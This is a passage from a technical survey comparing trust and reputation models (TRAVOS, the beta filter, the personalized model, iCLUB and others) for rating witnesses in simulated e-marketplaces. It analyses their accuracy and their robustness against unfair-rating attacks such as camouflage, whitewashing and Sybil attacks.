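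The witnesses were all accurate, all noisy, all lying, or an even mix of accurate witnesses and either noisy or lying ones. Teacy and colleagues ran 50 independent episodes for each setting and measured the average gap between the estimated and true success rates. They also varied the number of past interactions between the truster and each witness, which TRAVOS learns from. Their benchmark was a truster that always estimates a success rate of 0.5, which is off by 0.25 on average with these providers.

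Whenever some witnesses lied, TRAVOS's error was equal to or smaller than the filter's. TRAVOS's error also fell as the truster gained experience, while the filter's stayed the same because the filter keeps no record. When all 20 witnesses lied, both models did worse than the benchmark, but TRAVOS's error was smaller.

In the running example, if 20 liars each report eight failures for a seller that always delivers, the filter removes nobody because the reports agree, and its estimate is 1/162, or 0.01. TRAVOS with five bins gives each new witness an accuracy of only 0.2, so its estimate is 0.27. With experience, that estimate rises towards 0.5 but no further, because TRAVOS can only ignore the liars.

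Such a one-sided set of witnesses could plausibly arise. Teacy and colleagues point out that if nobody has dealt with a trustee yet, only agents with a reason to lie will offer an opinion about it.

They report that both models consistently beat the benchmark when half of the witnesses lied, which is hard to explain. If the liars mirror the honest witnesses, a provider that succeeds 80% of the time gets ten reports of about 0.8 and ten of about 0.2, and so does a provider that succeeds 20% of the time. Whatever estimate the filter gives for these reports, its errors for the two providers add up to at least 0.6, which is the total for a fixed answer of 0.5. The filter therefore can't beat the benchmark on average. Perhaps the simulated liars differed from the published description.

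The filter was more accurate in only one mixture, the one in which all the witnesses were noisy. Its advantage was small but statistically significant when the truster had fewer than ten past interactions with each witness. Teacy and colleagues attribute this to the noise having a mean of zero. If 20 reports are each off by about 0.2 in random directions, their average is off by only about 0.04, and the filter can reduce that error further by removing the most extreme reports.

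TRAVOS gives little weight to reports from new witnesses, which probably matters as well. By its published formulas, 20 new and perfectly accurate witnesses who each report eight good dealings produce an estimate of only 0.73, while the filter gives 0.99. The filter should therefore have been more accurate at first with accurate witnesses too, although Teacy and colleagues report that TRAVOS led in every mixture except the all-noisy one.

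### A market with 90 buyers

In 2008 Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen compared the filter, TRAVOS and the personalized model in a simulated market with six sellers and 90 buyers, who also served as one another's witnesses. Two sellers never cheated, two cheated in 25% of their dealings and two in 50%. The share of dishonest buyers ranged from 20% to 80% across runs. A third of the buyers placed 20 orders each, a third 40 and a third 60. The market ran for 60 days, and each day six new buyers replaced six who left.

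A buyer estimated each seller's success rate from the witnesses' ratings alone. Sellers with an estimate above 0.7 could bid for the buyer's order, and the buyer took the most profitable offer. If no seller qualified, the buyer could let those with estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 bid. The buyer gained the difference between the product's value and its price if the order arrived, and lost the price if cheated.

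Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen measured the buyers' success rate, their profit, and how well each model identified the dishonest buyers. For the last of these they used *Matthews correlation coefficient*,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP is the number of liars the model catches, FN the number it misses, TN the number of honest buyers it accepts and FP the number it wrongly rejects. The coefficient is 1 for perfect detection, 0 for guessing and −1 if every verdict is wrong. For example, suppose 27 of the 90 buyers lie. A model that catches 20 of them but also rejects ten honest buyers scores 0.57.

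The personalized model scored highest at every share of dishonest buyers, followed by TRAVOS and then the filter. Success rates and profits followed much the same pattern. When half of the buyers were dishonest, the filter did about as well as guessing, because an even split leads it to reject nearly everyone. When most buyers were dishonest, it did much worse than guessing, because it rejected the honest buyers and kept the dishonest ones.

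With 30% of buyers dishonest, the personalized model and the filter were both more accurate than TRAVOS during the first ten days, when buyers were new, because they could use everybody's ratings. The filter became less accurate as ratings accumulated, and after day 30 it fell below TRAVOS.

Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen also separated buyers who made many purchases from those who made few. The personalized model beat TRAVOS for both groups, but by more for buyers with few purchases, and the gap shrank from day to day. This is probably because TRAVOS eventually collects the private evidence it lacks at first.

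In the scenario with changing sellers, each seller was dishonest for 25% or 50% of the 60 days. Some spread their dishonest days evenly, some started honest and became dishonest, and others did the reverse. Over 500 runs for each type, the personalized model improved steadily and its results hardly varied. TRAVOS's average score fell sharply after day 45, and its results varied widely in the first and last 15 days.

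TRAVOS does badly here because it counts changes in a seller's behavior as errors by the witnesses. Suppose an honest witness has an accuracy of 0.91 after ten good outcomes. If it praises a seller that then turns bad, three failures cut its accuracy to 0.30, although everything it reported was true. The personalized model largely avoids this by comparing only ratings from the same short period.

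Sellers that switched once from honest to dishonest did the most damage, making TRAVOS almost as inaccurate as guessing. Sellers that switched three or five times caused smaller swings. Sellers that began dishonestly did less harm because buyers stopped admitting them to auctions, after which their behaviour no longer affected how buyers judged the witnesses.

Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen left the filter out of this experiment, so it shows that one form of weighting handles changing sellers better than another, but not that weighting outperforms filtering.

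**Floods of ratings.** The last scenario has the opposite gap because it tested only the filter. In this experiment, the filter gradually began to reject honest buyers. The ratings that caused this were fair, and there was no flood of unfair ones.

Three years later, Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, reported further experiments in the same market. The main addition was a version of the personalized model that used only the buyer's private evidence. It missed more liars than the full version at every level of buyer experience, and the difference was largest for inexperienced buyers. This supports combining the two kinds of evidence, at least when most buyers are honest.

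Zhang also compared the personalized model with TRAVOS separately on missed liars and wrongly rejected honest buyers, and the personalized model did better on both. A further test varied how quickly the model discounted older ratings when sellers changed. Slower discounting made its results less stable, but their standard deviation stayed below 0.12, so the model's success with changing sellers did not depend much on that setting.

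### Seven models in thousands of markets

The filter did better in a larger set of simulations. Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang (2013), in *A Framework to Choose Trust Models for Different E-Marketplace Environments*, ran seven models in 972 simulated markets and recorded which model estimated the sellers with the smallest average error. Irissappane and Zhang (2015), in *A Case-Based Reasoning Framework to Choose Trust Models for Different E-Marketplace Environments*, extended this to 2,268 markets.

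The larger set covered every combination of several settings, including the number of sellers (10, 25 or 50), the total number of ratings (seven values between 50 and 250) and the ratio of unfair to fair ratings (1:4, 1:1 or 4:1). Both studies included familiar models as well as Prob-Cog, which first removes witnesses whose ratings differ too much from the truster's own and then scores the rest.

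| Model | Approach | Times best, 972 markets | Times best, 2,268 markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | Weighting | 223 | 979 |
| Prob-Cog | Filtering, then weighting | 210 | 755 |
| Quantile filter | Filtering | 163 | 733 |
| TRAVOS | Weighting | 134 | 448 |
| iCLUB | Filtering | 44 | 306 |
| BLADE | Translation | 181 | 253 |
| Yu and Singh's model | Weighting | 17 | 190 |

The last column adds up to more than 2,268 because each model that tied for first received a point. The quantile filter came first more often than TRAVOS in both sets, reversing the 2006 and 2008 rankings. In the larger set, the two pure filters averaged 520 first places each and the three weighting models averaged 539, so neither approach had a clear lead.

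The number of ratings probably explains much of this. With at most 250 ratings in a market of at least ten sellers, a truster can rarely learn much about individual witnesses. The markets in the 2008 comparison had only six sellers, so buyers and witnesses soon had experience with many of the same ones.

A test with extremely sparse markets supports this explanation. Irissappane and Zhang created 36 markets in which each buyer gave each seller an average of 0.1 ratings. The quantile filter and Prob-Cog had smaller errors than the other models. In 160 large markets, with more than 50 sellers, 80 buyers and 100 ratings, iCLUB, TRAVOS and the personalized model did best. iCLUB is a filter, but it relies on the truster's own experience where it can.

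They also created 35 markets in which both sellers and witnesses changed their behaviour. The personalized model and BLADE had smaller errors than the other models, including the quantile filter. This comparison fills part of the gap left by Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen.

The best-performing model in these markets could still be inaccurate. In another 100 random markets, sellers' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an average error of about 0.25. The personalized model, the best single model there, had an average error of 0.30. Choosing the best model for each market in hindsight reduced the error only to 0.22.

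The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking sellers. Irissappane and Zhang gave a buyer 5 points for choosing a seller with a success rate above 0.5 and took away 5 for any other choice. Buyers who used the model recommended for their market averaged 2.20 points, so they chose a good seller about 72% of the time.

The tallies also depend on how many settings were tested for each model. Irissappane and Zhang tested nine settings each for the personalized model and Prob-Cog, five for TRAVOS and four for the quantile filter. They scored each model by its best setting in each market, so models with more settings had more chances to win. The filter's four settings cut off between 5% and 50% of the curve at each end, so none used the usual 1%.

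### How reliable is the evidence?

*Decision making matters* (Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues, 2013) criticises how researchers usually test trust models. Designers build their own test, choose situations that highlight their model's strengths, and often find that it wins. These comparisons fit that pattern fairly well. TRAVOS won the test run by its designers, and the personalized model won those run by its creators, Zhang and Cohen. Zhang also co-wrote the two larger studies, in which the personalized model again came first most often.

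The ranking of TRAVOS above the quantile filter has somewhat better support, because Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen designed neither model and got the same result in their main experiment as Teacy and colleagues. However, they chose the number of bins that gave TRAVOS its best results, but gave the filter fixed limits. It is also still unclear whether the filter's lower limit was 0.01 or 0.1, because Zhang's later article gives both values.

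Tuning helped the personalized model even more. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen chose the weight of its private evidence that gave the best results, and once more than half of the buyers were dishonest, that weight excluded public opinion entirely. A real truster would have to know that most witnesses were lying to make the same choice. Zhang acknowledges that inexperienced buyers may not be able to achieve the best performance and leaves a method for doing so to future work.

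Jelenc and colleagues raise another problem, which applies to the 2008 market. A trust model affects which sellers the truster deals with, and therefore what the truster learns next, so two models that start with the same evidence can soon be working with different data. When they ran five well-known models with two rules for choosing partners, the choice of rule changed how well the models performed. They recommend giving every model the same experience and reports, and scoring its estimates directly. The 2006 test comes closer to this, because the truster assessed all 101 providers whatever it thought of them.

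The 2008 rule for choosing sellers also weakens the link between accurate estimates and successful purchases. A buyer that knows every seller's true success rate still considers sellers that cheat a quarter of the time, since their success rate of 0.75 is above the threshold of 0.7. It may then choose one of them for its lower price.

These studies tested few filtering methods. The quantile filter was the only one tested in 2006 and 2008, and only the larger studies added iCLUB. A version that removes one witness at a time might have avoided some of the filter's failures, but none of these studies included one. The liars were also simple. In the 2008 market they lied fairly consistently, and Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen left for future work liars who collude, act strategically or are honest about some sellers. Irissappane and Zhang cite a later test by Zhang in which TRAVOS had the advantage when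 experienced buyers faced witnesses who lied only about particular sellers. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) tests both approaches against six attacks that are more deliberate.

The Agent Reputation and Trust competition, in which agents appraised paintings and could buy opinions from one another, offered a neutral testing ground. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen chose not to use it because their three models needed a simpler market with good-or-bad ratings. They also noted that the 2006 winner, which Teacy helped design, ignored what other agents said about one another's reputations.

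The closest thing to a test on real data uses film ratings from IMDb. Irissappane and Zhang treated 40 directors as sellers and 188 users as buyers, then added simulated bad-mouthing to create 48 markets. They had first removed outlying ratings and kept only highly rated directors, which made the honest ratings unusually uniform.

In the published counts for these markets, an automatic selector recommended the personalized model 22 times, TRAVOS 13 times, iCLUB five times and the quantile filter three times. The selector picked the actual best model in 87.5% of cases. The personalized model and TRAVOS also did better on measured error in a separate set of 24 film markets with more than ten unfair ratings for every fair one. But Irissappane and Zhang had selected buyers with plenty of experience, which suits both models.

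Later work has not settled which approach is more accurate, and as of 2026 there seems to be no independent comparison of filtering and credibility weighting on real transactions with known unfair ratings. Parhizkar and colleagues tested TRAVOS against ITEA and three other models but included no quantile filter. In *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Babashov and Gini (2026) study five trust mechanisms, one of them similar to TRAVOS, but none is a filter.

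The table lists the conditions under which a study found a difference, or left one of the approaches out.

| Condition | More accurate approach | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the witnesses lie and the truster has experience of them | Weighting (TRAVOS) | Teacy and colleagues |
| All witnesses lie | Weighting (TRAVOS), but worse than always answering 0.5 | Teacy and colleagues |
| All witnesses are noisy, with fewer than ten past interactions each | Filtering, by a small margin | Teacy and colleagues |
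| Most buyers are dishonest | Weighting (personalized, then TRAVOS) | Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen |
| 30% of buyers are dishonest, first ten days | Filtering over TRAVOS; the personalized model also beats TRAVOS | Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen |
| 30% of buyers are dishonest, after day 30 | Weighting (TRAVOS and personalized) | Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen |
| Buyers give very few ratings | Filtering, alone or followed by weighting (Prob-Cog) | Irissappane and Zhang |
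| Large markets | No clear winner: iCLUB, TRAVOS and personalized all do well | Irissappane and Zhang |
| Sellers and witnesses change their behaviour | Weighting (personalized) or translation (BLADE) | Irissappane and Zhang |
| More than ten unfair ratings for every fair one, experienced buyers | Weighting (personalized and TRAVOS) | Irissappane and Zhang |
| Buyers give many fair ratings | Not compared; the quantile filter gets worse | Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen |

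## Which attacks defeat each approach, and does combining them help?

The liars in those comparisons mostly kept the same identities and lied in the same way throughout. Zhang and colleagues tested more deliberate attackers in 2012. They ran six attacks against two filters (the beta system with its quantile filter, and iCLUB) and two weighting models (TRAVOS and the personalized model), and none of the four withstood them all.

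In the *constant attack*, dishonest buyers always praise dishonest sellers and criticise honest ones. In the *camouflage attack*, they rate ordinary sellers fairly to gain credibility, then start to lie. In the *whitewashing attack*, each dishonest buyer posts one unfair rating, drops the account and comes back the next day under a new name. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack with the attackers in the minority and again with them in the majority. They call the majority versions *Sybil attacks*, a term for attacks in which one party controls many accounts.

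### How the four models did

The simulated market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers, and half of the sellers were honest. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, together received half of all purchases, and the attackers worked for the dishonest one. Each buyer made one purchase a day for 100 days. In the minority attacks, 14 buyers were honest and six were not, and in the majority attacks these numbers were reversed. When an honest buyer chose between the two large sellers, it went to the one its trust model rated higher.

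If S_H and S_D are the total sales of the honest and the dishonest large seller, a model's robustness score is

(S_H − S_D) / (number of honest buyers × 100 × 0.5)

The denominator is the number of purchases that honest buyers should make from the two large sellers, which is 700 with 14 honest buyers and 300 with six. A score of 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest seller, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. A score of 0.84 means they chose the honest one about 92% of the time. The table gives averages over 50 runs. One score is slightly above 1 because the large sellers' share of purchases was not exactly half in every run.

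| Model | Constant | Camouflage | Whitewashing | Constant, majority | Camouflage, majority | Whitewashing, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system with filter | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalized | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |

The beta filter failed against a lying majority, as expected, but it also failed against a minority of whitewashers. Suppose 14 honest buyers have each had 25 good dealings with a seller, and whitewashers have left 75 bad ratings from 75 different accounts. The pooled estimate is 351/427, or 0.82. An account with a single bad rating has an upper limit of 0.90, which is above the pooled estimate, so all 75 false ratings pass. Each honest buyer has a lower limit of 0.84, which is also above the pooled estimate,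 so the filter removes all 14, and the final estimate is 1/77, or 0.01.

Earlier in such a market, with ten good dealings per honest buyer and 30 false ratings, the honest buyers' lower limit would be only 0.66 and the filter would remove nobody. Consistent with this, the honest seller in the simulation led at first, and the dishonest one overtook it in total sales around day 45. Whitewashing works against this filter because the filter can almost never reject a new account with one rating, yet it rejects honest witnesses more easily as their records grow.

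iCLUB's scores of −0.09 and −0.16 are averages of very different runs, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.26. A buyer that has dealt with one of the large sellers can judge it from its own experience, but must rely on the lying majority for the other. It may therefore know that the dishonest seller is bad and still believe that the honest one is worse. If each of the six honest buyers settled on one seller at random and stayed there, the scores would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is not far from the result under the constant attack.

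Camouflaged attackers did iCLUB little harm, even when they were in the majority. While they were still building credibility, the honest buyers gained enough experience with the honest large seller to ignore the attackers' later ratings of it.

TRAVOS and the personalized model recovered from a constantly lying majority once they had identified the liars. Camouflage, in which attackers rate honestly before they begin to lie, was harder for TRAVOS because most attackers ended up with a credibility slightly above 0.5. In the personalized model, the attackers' private scores kept falling after the lying began, and the model recovered.

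Both weighting models scored −1.00 against a whitewashing majority, meaning that each honest buyer bought from the dishonest seller about 50 times and never learned to avoid it. After ten failures and no successes with a seller, a buyer would estimate the seller's success rate at 1/12 from its own dealings, and TRAVOS, as Teacy and colleagues designed it, consults witnesses only when those dealings are too few. The simulated buyers evidently relied much less on their own dealings. The result therefore shows how badly witnesses' ratings can mislead buyers who use a weighting model, but it probably exaggerates how long a real buyer would go on being cheated.

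### Why mild penalties fail

A weighting model can correctly give every liar less credibility than every honest witness and still reach the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 14 liars, each with a credibility of 0.4, and six honest witnesses, each with 0.6. Everyone reports one dealing with an honest seller. The estimate is

(0.6 × 6 + 1) / (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 + 2) = 4.6/11.2 = 0.41

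The dishonest seller gets 0.59, so the truster chooses it over the honest one. If the credibilities were 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the honest seller would get 0.73 and the dishonest one 0.27.

A general condition follows from the same formula. Let there be H honest witnesses with credibility h and L liars with credibility l, all reporting one dealing. The honest seller's estimate is (hH + 1)/(hH + lL + 2), which is above 1/2 only if hH is greater than lL. Rearranged, this is

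l/h < H/L

With credibility weighting, honest witnesses outweigh liars only if the ratio of the liars' credibility to the honest witnesses' is lower than the number of honest witnesses divided by the number of liars. With six honest witnesses and 14 liars, the limit is 6/14, or about 0.43. If the liars' credibility is 0.4 and the honest witnesses' is 0.6, the ratio is about 0.67, so the liars still outweigh the honest witnesses. If some witnesses report more dealings than others, the limit is the number of dealings honest witnesses report divided by the number liars report.

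This explains why camouflage hurt TRAVOS only when the attackers were in the majority. With 14 honest witnesses and six attackers, the attackers win only if their credibility is more than 14/6, or 2.3, times that of the honest witnesses. With the numbers reversed, the threshold falls to 6/14, or 0.43, so a credibility slightly above 0.5 is more than enough for the attackers to win.

The condition also shows why a whitewashing majority is so effective. In the test, a new account started with a credibility of 0.5. An honest witness can have at most 1, so the ratio can't fall below 0.5, and 14 new accounts outweigh six honest witnesses however well the truster knows the honest ones. More generally, if new accounts start with a credibility of s, they win whenever they outnumber the honest witnesses by more than 1/s to one.

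The result therefore depends heavily on the starting score of 0.5. The five-bin version of TRAVOS that Teacy and colleagues published starts new witnesses at 0.2. If each rating were simply multiplied by its witness's credibility, six honest witnesses would outweigh 14 such accounts once the honest witnesses' credibility exceeded 0.47. An attacker would then need more than five accounts for every honest witness to be sure of outweighing them.

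### Does the order of the two steps matter?

Zhang and colleagues tried combining the approaches in two ways. The first filters the ratings and then weights those that remain. The second starts with the weights:

1. Use a weighting model to calculate each witness's credibility.
2. Remove every witness whose credibility is below 0.5.
3. Apply a filter to the remaining ratings and combine the survivors at full weight.

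In the example with credibilities of 0.4 and 0.6, step 2 removes all 14 liars. The six honest ratings remain, and the honest seller's estimate rises from 0.41 to 7/8, or 0.88. The cut-off separates the two groups completely despite the small difference in their credibility, so the truster no longer needs the ratio to fall below 3/7.

| First step, then second | Constant | Camouflage | Whitewashing | Constant, majority | Camouflage, majority | Whitewashing, majority |
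|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta filter, TRAVOS | 0.89 | 0.87 | −0.55 | −1.01 | −0.55 | −0.59 |
| Beta filter, personalized | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| iCLUB, TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| iCLUB, personalized | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| TRAVOS, beta filter | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |
| TRAVOS, iCLUB | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
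| Personalized, beta filter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Personalized, iCLUB | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Applying the beta filter before credibility weighting adds almost no protection. In the same four attacks that defeat the filter on its own, it removes the honest witnesses' ratings, and weighting can't restore them.

Weighting witnesses first and then filtering their ratings withstood all six attacks in three of the four pairings. The exception was TRAVOS followed by the beta filter, which scored −0.57 against a camouflaged majority. TRAVOS gave most of these attackers weights slightly above 0.5, so they passed the cut-off, and the beta filter then favoured their ratings because they were the majority. TRAVOS followed by iCLUB scored 0.91 against the same attack because iCLUB could compare the ratings with the buyer's own.

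Zhang and colleagues conclude that weighting should come first. Their figures support this for the beta filter but much less clearly for iCLUB. Both pairings that began with iCLUB scored at least 0.67 against every attack, whereas against a whitewashing majority iCLUB alone scored −0.16 and the weighting models −1.00. The combination probably does better because the filter doesn't have to catch every liar. If new accounts have a credibility of 0.5 and the six honest witnesses have 0.9, the honest witnesses outweigh up to ten liars, so iCLUB would need to remove only four of 14 liars. Prob-Cog, which did well in Irissappane and Zhang's comparison, also filters before weighting.

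The table also doesn't show how much the final filter contributes when the weights come first, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the cut-off on its own. If the cut-off has already removed every attacker, adding up the remaining ratings would work as well as filtering them.

### Would the combined defence work elsewhere?

The cut-off of 0.5 equals the starting score of a new account. The rule removes only witnesses below 0.5, so a newcomer's ratings count in full even though the truster knows nothing about the newcomer. If the rule also removed witnesses at exactly 0.5, it would exclude every honest newcomer, and on the first day of a market it would exclude everyone.

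The combined models therefore depend on a whitewasher's credibility dropping below 0.5 after one rating. Zhang and colleagues report that it did, but for the personalized model this is hard to derive from the published formulas. An account whose only rating agrees with a lying majority has a public credibility of 2/3. If the truster's own experience contradicts that rating, the account's private credibility is 1/3. The combined score is below 0.5 only if private credibility gets more than half of the weight after a single comparison, and in Zhang and Cohen's examples that takes at least ten comparisons.

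Sellers in this market were also perfectly consistent. Honest ones always delivered and dishonest ones never did, so two honest buyers could never disagree about a seller. If sellers instead delivered 75% of the time, two honest ratings of the same seller would agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. After five comparisons, an honest witness would have a 28% chance of a private credibility below 0.5. The cut-off would then discard that witness's information, while a weighting model would still use most of it.

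The buyers also had unusually many sellers in common. Each made about 50 purchases from the 18 smaller sellers over the 100 days, so by the end any two buyers had rated nearly all the same sellers. On a site like eBay, where buyers share fewer sellers, most witnesses would still be close to their starting score.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues chose the attackers' strategies before they built the combined defence. An attacker that knew about the cut-off could rate one ordinary seller truthfully for every lie about its target. In the personalized model, its private credibility would rise to 2/3 after the first true rating, fall to 2/4 after the first lie, rise to 3/5, fall to 3/6, and so on. It would never fall below 0.5, so if the buyer relied on private scores, all of this attacker's ratings would count in full. Plain weighting would have halved their weight. Fourteen such attackers would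 all pass the cut-off, and most of the witnesses reaching the beta filter would then be liars. Only a second step that uses the buyer's own experience, such as iCLUB, might still stop them.

An attacker could also lower the scores of honest witnesses. Wang, Muller and colleagues, in *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, describe an existing attack called *RepTrap*, which exploits models that judge witnesses by the majority. The attackers look for sellers with only a few honest ratings and outvote the honest raters, who then appear to be wrong while the attackers appear to be right. Suppose an honest witness has agreed with the majority on eight sellers, which gives it a public credibility of 9/10. If attackers outvote it on ten obscure sellers, its score drops to 9/20, below the cut-off, while an attacker that took part in all ten votes has 11/12.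 The attackers need a majority only among the raters of those ten sellers, so they can be a small minority in the market as a whole.

How much useful information the cut-off itself loses depends on the number of possible answers. In the two-option case that Muller and colleagues analysed, removing a witness loses nothing in the worst case if its probability of honesty is at most 1/2, the same as the cut-off in the 2012 test. With n options the limit is 1/n, so with ten options a cut-off of 0.5 would discard useful witnesses. The argument also assumes that credibility scores are accurate probabilities, and a score of 0.5 for every newcomer may not be accurate.

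Zhang and colleagues left attacks by sellers for later work. They cite experiments by Kerr and Cohen in which combinations of seller tricks defeated every trust model tested. For instance, a seller can take many orders without shipping anything before the first buyers realise that their goods aren't coming. In *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, a longer account of the same 2012 experiments, Lizi Zhang argues that a combined model makes honesty the only way for a seller to gain sales, so sellers have less reason to hire attackers. This argument holds only while the attackers keep to the six strategies and the sellers don't change their behaviour.

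### Attacks that people designed

*A Fuzzy Logic Based Reputation Model Against Unfair Ratings* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2013) used attacks from a competition in which human players tried to lower the score of one product. The ordinary ratings were real ones from the website Douban, where 300 users had rated 300 products from 1 to 5 over 150 days, and 134 of these users had rated the target. Each player controlled 20 extra accounts, and the player who moved the score furthest won a prize. The players submitted 13,084 attacks.

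Liu and colleagues compared their model with an earlier credibility model by Weng and colleagues, and with no defence. They measured how far each attack moved the target's score for the average user and for the most affected user.

| Shift in the target's score from one attack | No defence | Credibility model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | Below 0.8, most often 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 in every attack | Below 0.1 in 99.85% of attacks |
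| Most affected user | The same, since everyone sees one score | At least 1.0 in every attack, and nearly 3 in nine | Below 0.4 in every attack |

The credibility model helped the average user but harmed the most affected one. Some users had rated so few products that the model gave other honest users very low credibility. The attackers had rated enough of the same products to look more credible, so their ratings dominated. When Liu and colleagues merged several attacks, the most affected user was worse off with the credibility model than with no defence until the number of attacks exceeded four (80 accounts). Average results can therefore hide the main danger of personal credibility scores, that a truster with little experience may end up trusting mostly attackers.

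Their own model is also a weighting model. It scores each rating by its age, by how closely the witness's past ratings match the truster's, and by how many products the witness has rated. It combines the three scores with rules such as "if all three are high, the weight is very high". *Fuzzy logic* lets a score be partly "medium" and partly "high", so the weight changes gradually.

Five attacks did more damage to the average user under the fuzzy model than under the older one, and all five used camouflage. The players had rated other products fairly before attacking the target. This made their accounts look like those of honest users, and the number of products they had rated made them look experienced. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, the experience score reaches its maximum after 20 products, which an attacker can easily rate. Liu and colleagues suggest removing ratings that differ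 from the majority before weighting the rest, but note that this fails when most ratings are unfair, as happened in the pairings that began with the beta filter.

The players did not design their attacks against the fuzzy model, which may partly explain its lead over the credibility model. The competition still tests a defence against many more strategies than the six in the 2012 study, and the players had an incentive to find effective ones.

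### The most damaging lies

Testing a trust model against particular attacks can't show that it will withstand others. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, instead looked for the lies that leave the truster with the least information.

Suppose a witness has had n dealings with a seller and reports how many were good. The truster knows n and considers every possible number of good dealings equally likely beforehand. The witness is honest with probability p, and a dishonest witness can report any number. When p is not too small, a dishonest witness best hides the true number by choosing uniformly at random among the n false ones. Always reporting the opposite would be a poor strategy, because a truster that knows the pattern can reverse it.

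With this strategy, a report names the true number with probability p and any given false number with probability (1 − p)/n. The report is worthless when these are equal, which happens at

p = 1/(n + 1)

For a single dealing this is 1/2, the usual requirement of an honest majority, but for eight dealings it is only 1/9. In the 20-witness example, six honest witnesses would report eight good dealings, while 14 liars choosing at random from 0 to 7 would report each number fewer than two times on average. The true number would probably still be the most common answer, even though 70% of the witnesses lied.

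If p is below 1/(n + 1), a liar must sometimes tell the truth to remain uninformative. Wang and colleagues compare this to a game with three cards: an ace, a king and a queen. If Alice holds the king and knows that Bob always lies about his card, she can infer that he has the ace when he claims to have the queen.

A liar that wants to hide the seller's success rate, rather than the exact number of good dealings, can do slightly better than lying at random by favouring lies far from the truth. With two dealings and p = 2/3, lying at random leaves the truster 0.22 bits of information about the success rate, while favouring the opposite extreme leaves 0.19 bits.

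Wang and colleagues turned this analysis into a way of reading reports, *induced trust computation*. The truster assumes that dishonest witnesses use the most damaging strategy, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each possible number of good dealings, calculate the probability that it is the true one, given the report.
2. Take the beta curve that belongs to each number.
3. Average the curves, using the probabilities from step 1 as weights.

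Suppose a witness with p = 0.3 reports eight good dealings out of eight. If liars choose their numbers at random, the true number is 8 with probability 0.3 and each of the other numbers with probability 0.0875, and the averaged estimate is 0.585. Multiplying the counts by 0.3 instead gives 3.4/4.4, or 0.77. Simple weighting produces a much higher estimate because it treats a doubtful report of eight successes as a reliable report of 2.4, while the new method allows for the number being invented.

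Wang and colleagues compared the method with TRAVOS, BLADE and MET in simulations with one witness at a time. When all the models knew the true value of p and the liars used the most damaging strategy, the method's predictions were closest to the truth whenever p was above 1/(n + 1). It also predicted better than the others under 90 randomly generated strategies, each mixed with the most damaging one in varying proportions. In a third test, it took its values of p from TRAVOS or MET and still predicted better than those models with the same values. The method therefore supplements credibility weighting, since it needs another model to supply the credibility scores.

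The tests with single witnesses leave out the situation that defeated most models in 2012. In the 20-witness example, suppose the truster knows only that 30% of witnesses are honest, and 14 liars all report eight failures. Under the method's assumptions, each of these reports multiplies the odds that the seller always fails, rather than always delivers, by 0.3/0.0875, or about 3.4. Each honest report has the opposite effect. Because there are eight more false reports than honest ones, the truster ends up with odds of about 19,000 to 1 that the seller always fails. Assuming that liars choose their reports at random is cautious for one report, but it leads the truster to treat 14 identical reports as very strong evidence.

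The truster avoids this mistake if it has learned each witness's credibility separately. If the 14 liars each have a score of 0.1, which is below 1/9, the method ignores them completely. The method therefore has its own cut-off, which depends on the number of dealings and is far below 0.5 when there are many.

*Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2015) measures how much a truster can learn from ratings when some witnesses collude. It treats each witness's true opinion as a separate coin toss, good or bad, so the opinions of 100 witnesses contain 100 bits of information. The truster knows how many witnesses are colluding, but not which ones. If 20 of the 100 collude by praising everyone, the truster can still recover 61 bits. By the calculation the paper uses for the strongest attack, 20 colluders could reduce this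 to about 31.

The attacks that researchers had used to test their models were much weaker than they could have been. Wang and colleagues examined an earlier test with ten honest witnesses and 20 attackers who praised everyone. That attack left about six bits of information, while the strongest attack would have left 0.03. They report 22.5 bits for attackers who always report the opposite of the truth, but their formula gives 5.2, so their claim that praising everyone does more harm than always lying is doubtful.

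In the strongest attack, colluders mix lies with true reports. With two colluders among four witnesses, both lie with probability 6/11, exactly one lies with probability 4/11, and both tell the truth with probability 1/11, so each colluder reports honestly about 27% of the time.

Attackers gain little by coordinating, by this measure. With ten attackers among 30 witnesses, the truster recovers at least 4.38 bits if they act independently and at least 4.34 if they collude. Collusion could still harm TRAVOS or the beta filter, because these figures apply to a truster that knows the attackers' strategy and makes perfect use of the ratings, and the models in the 2012 test were far from that.

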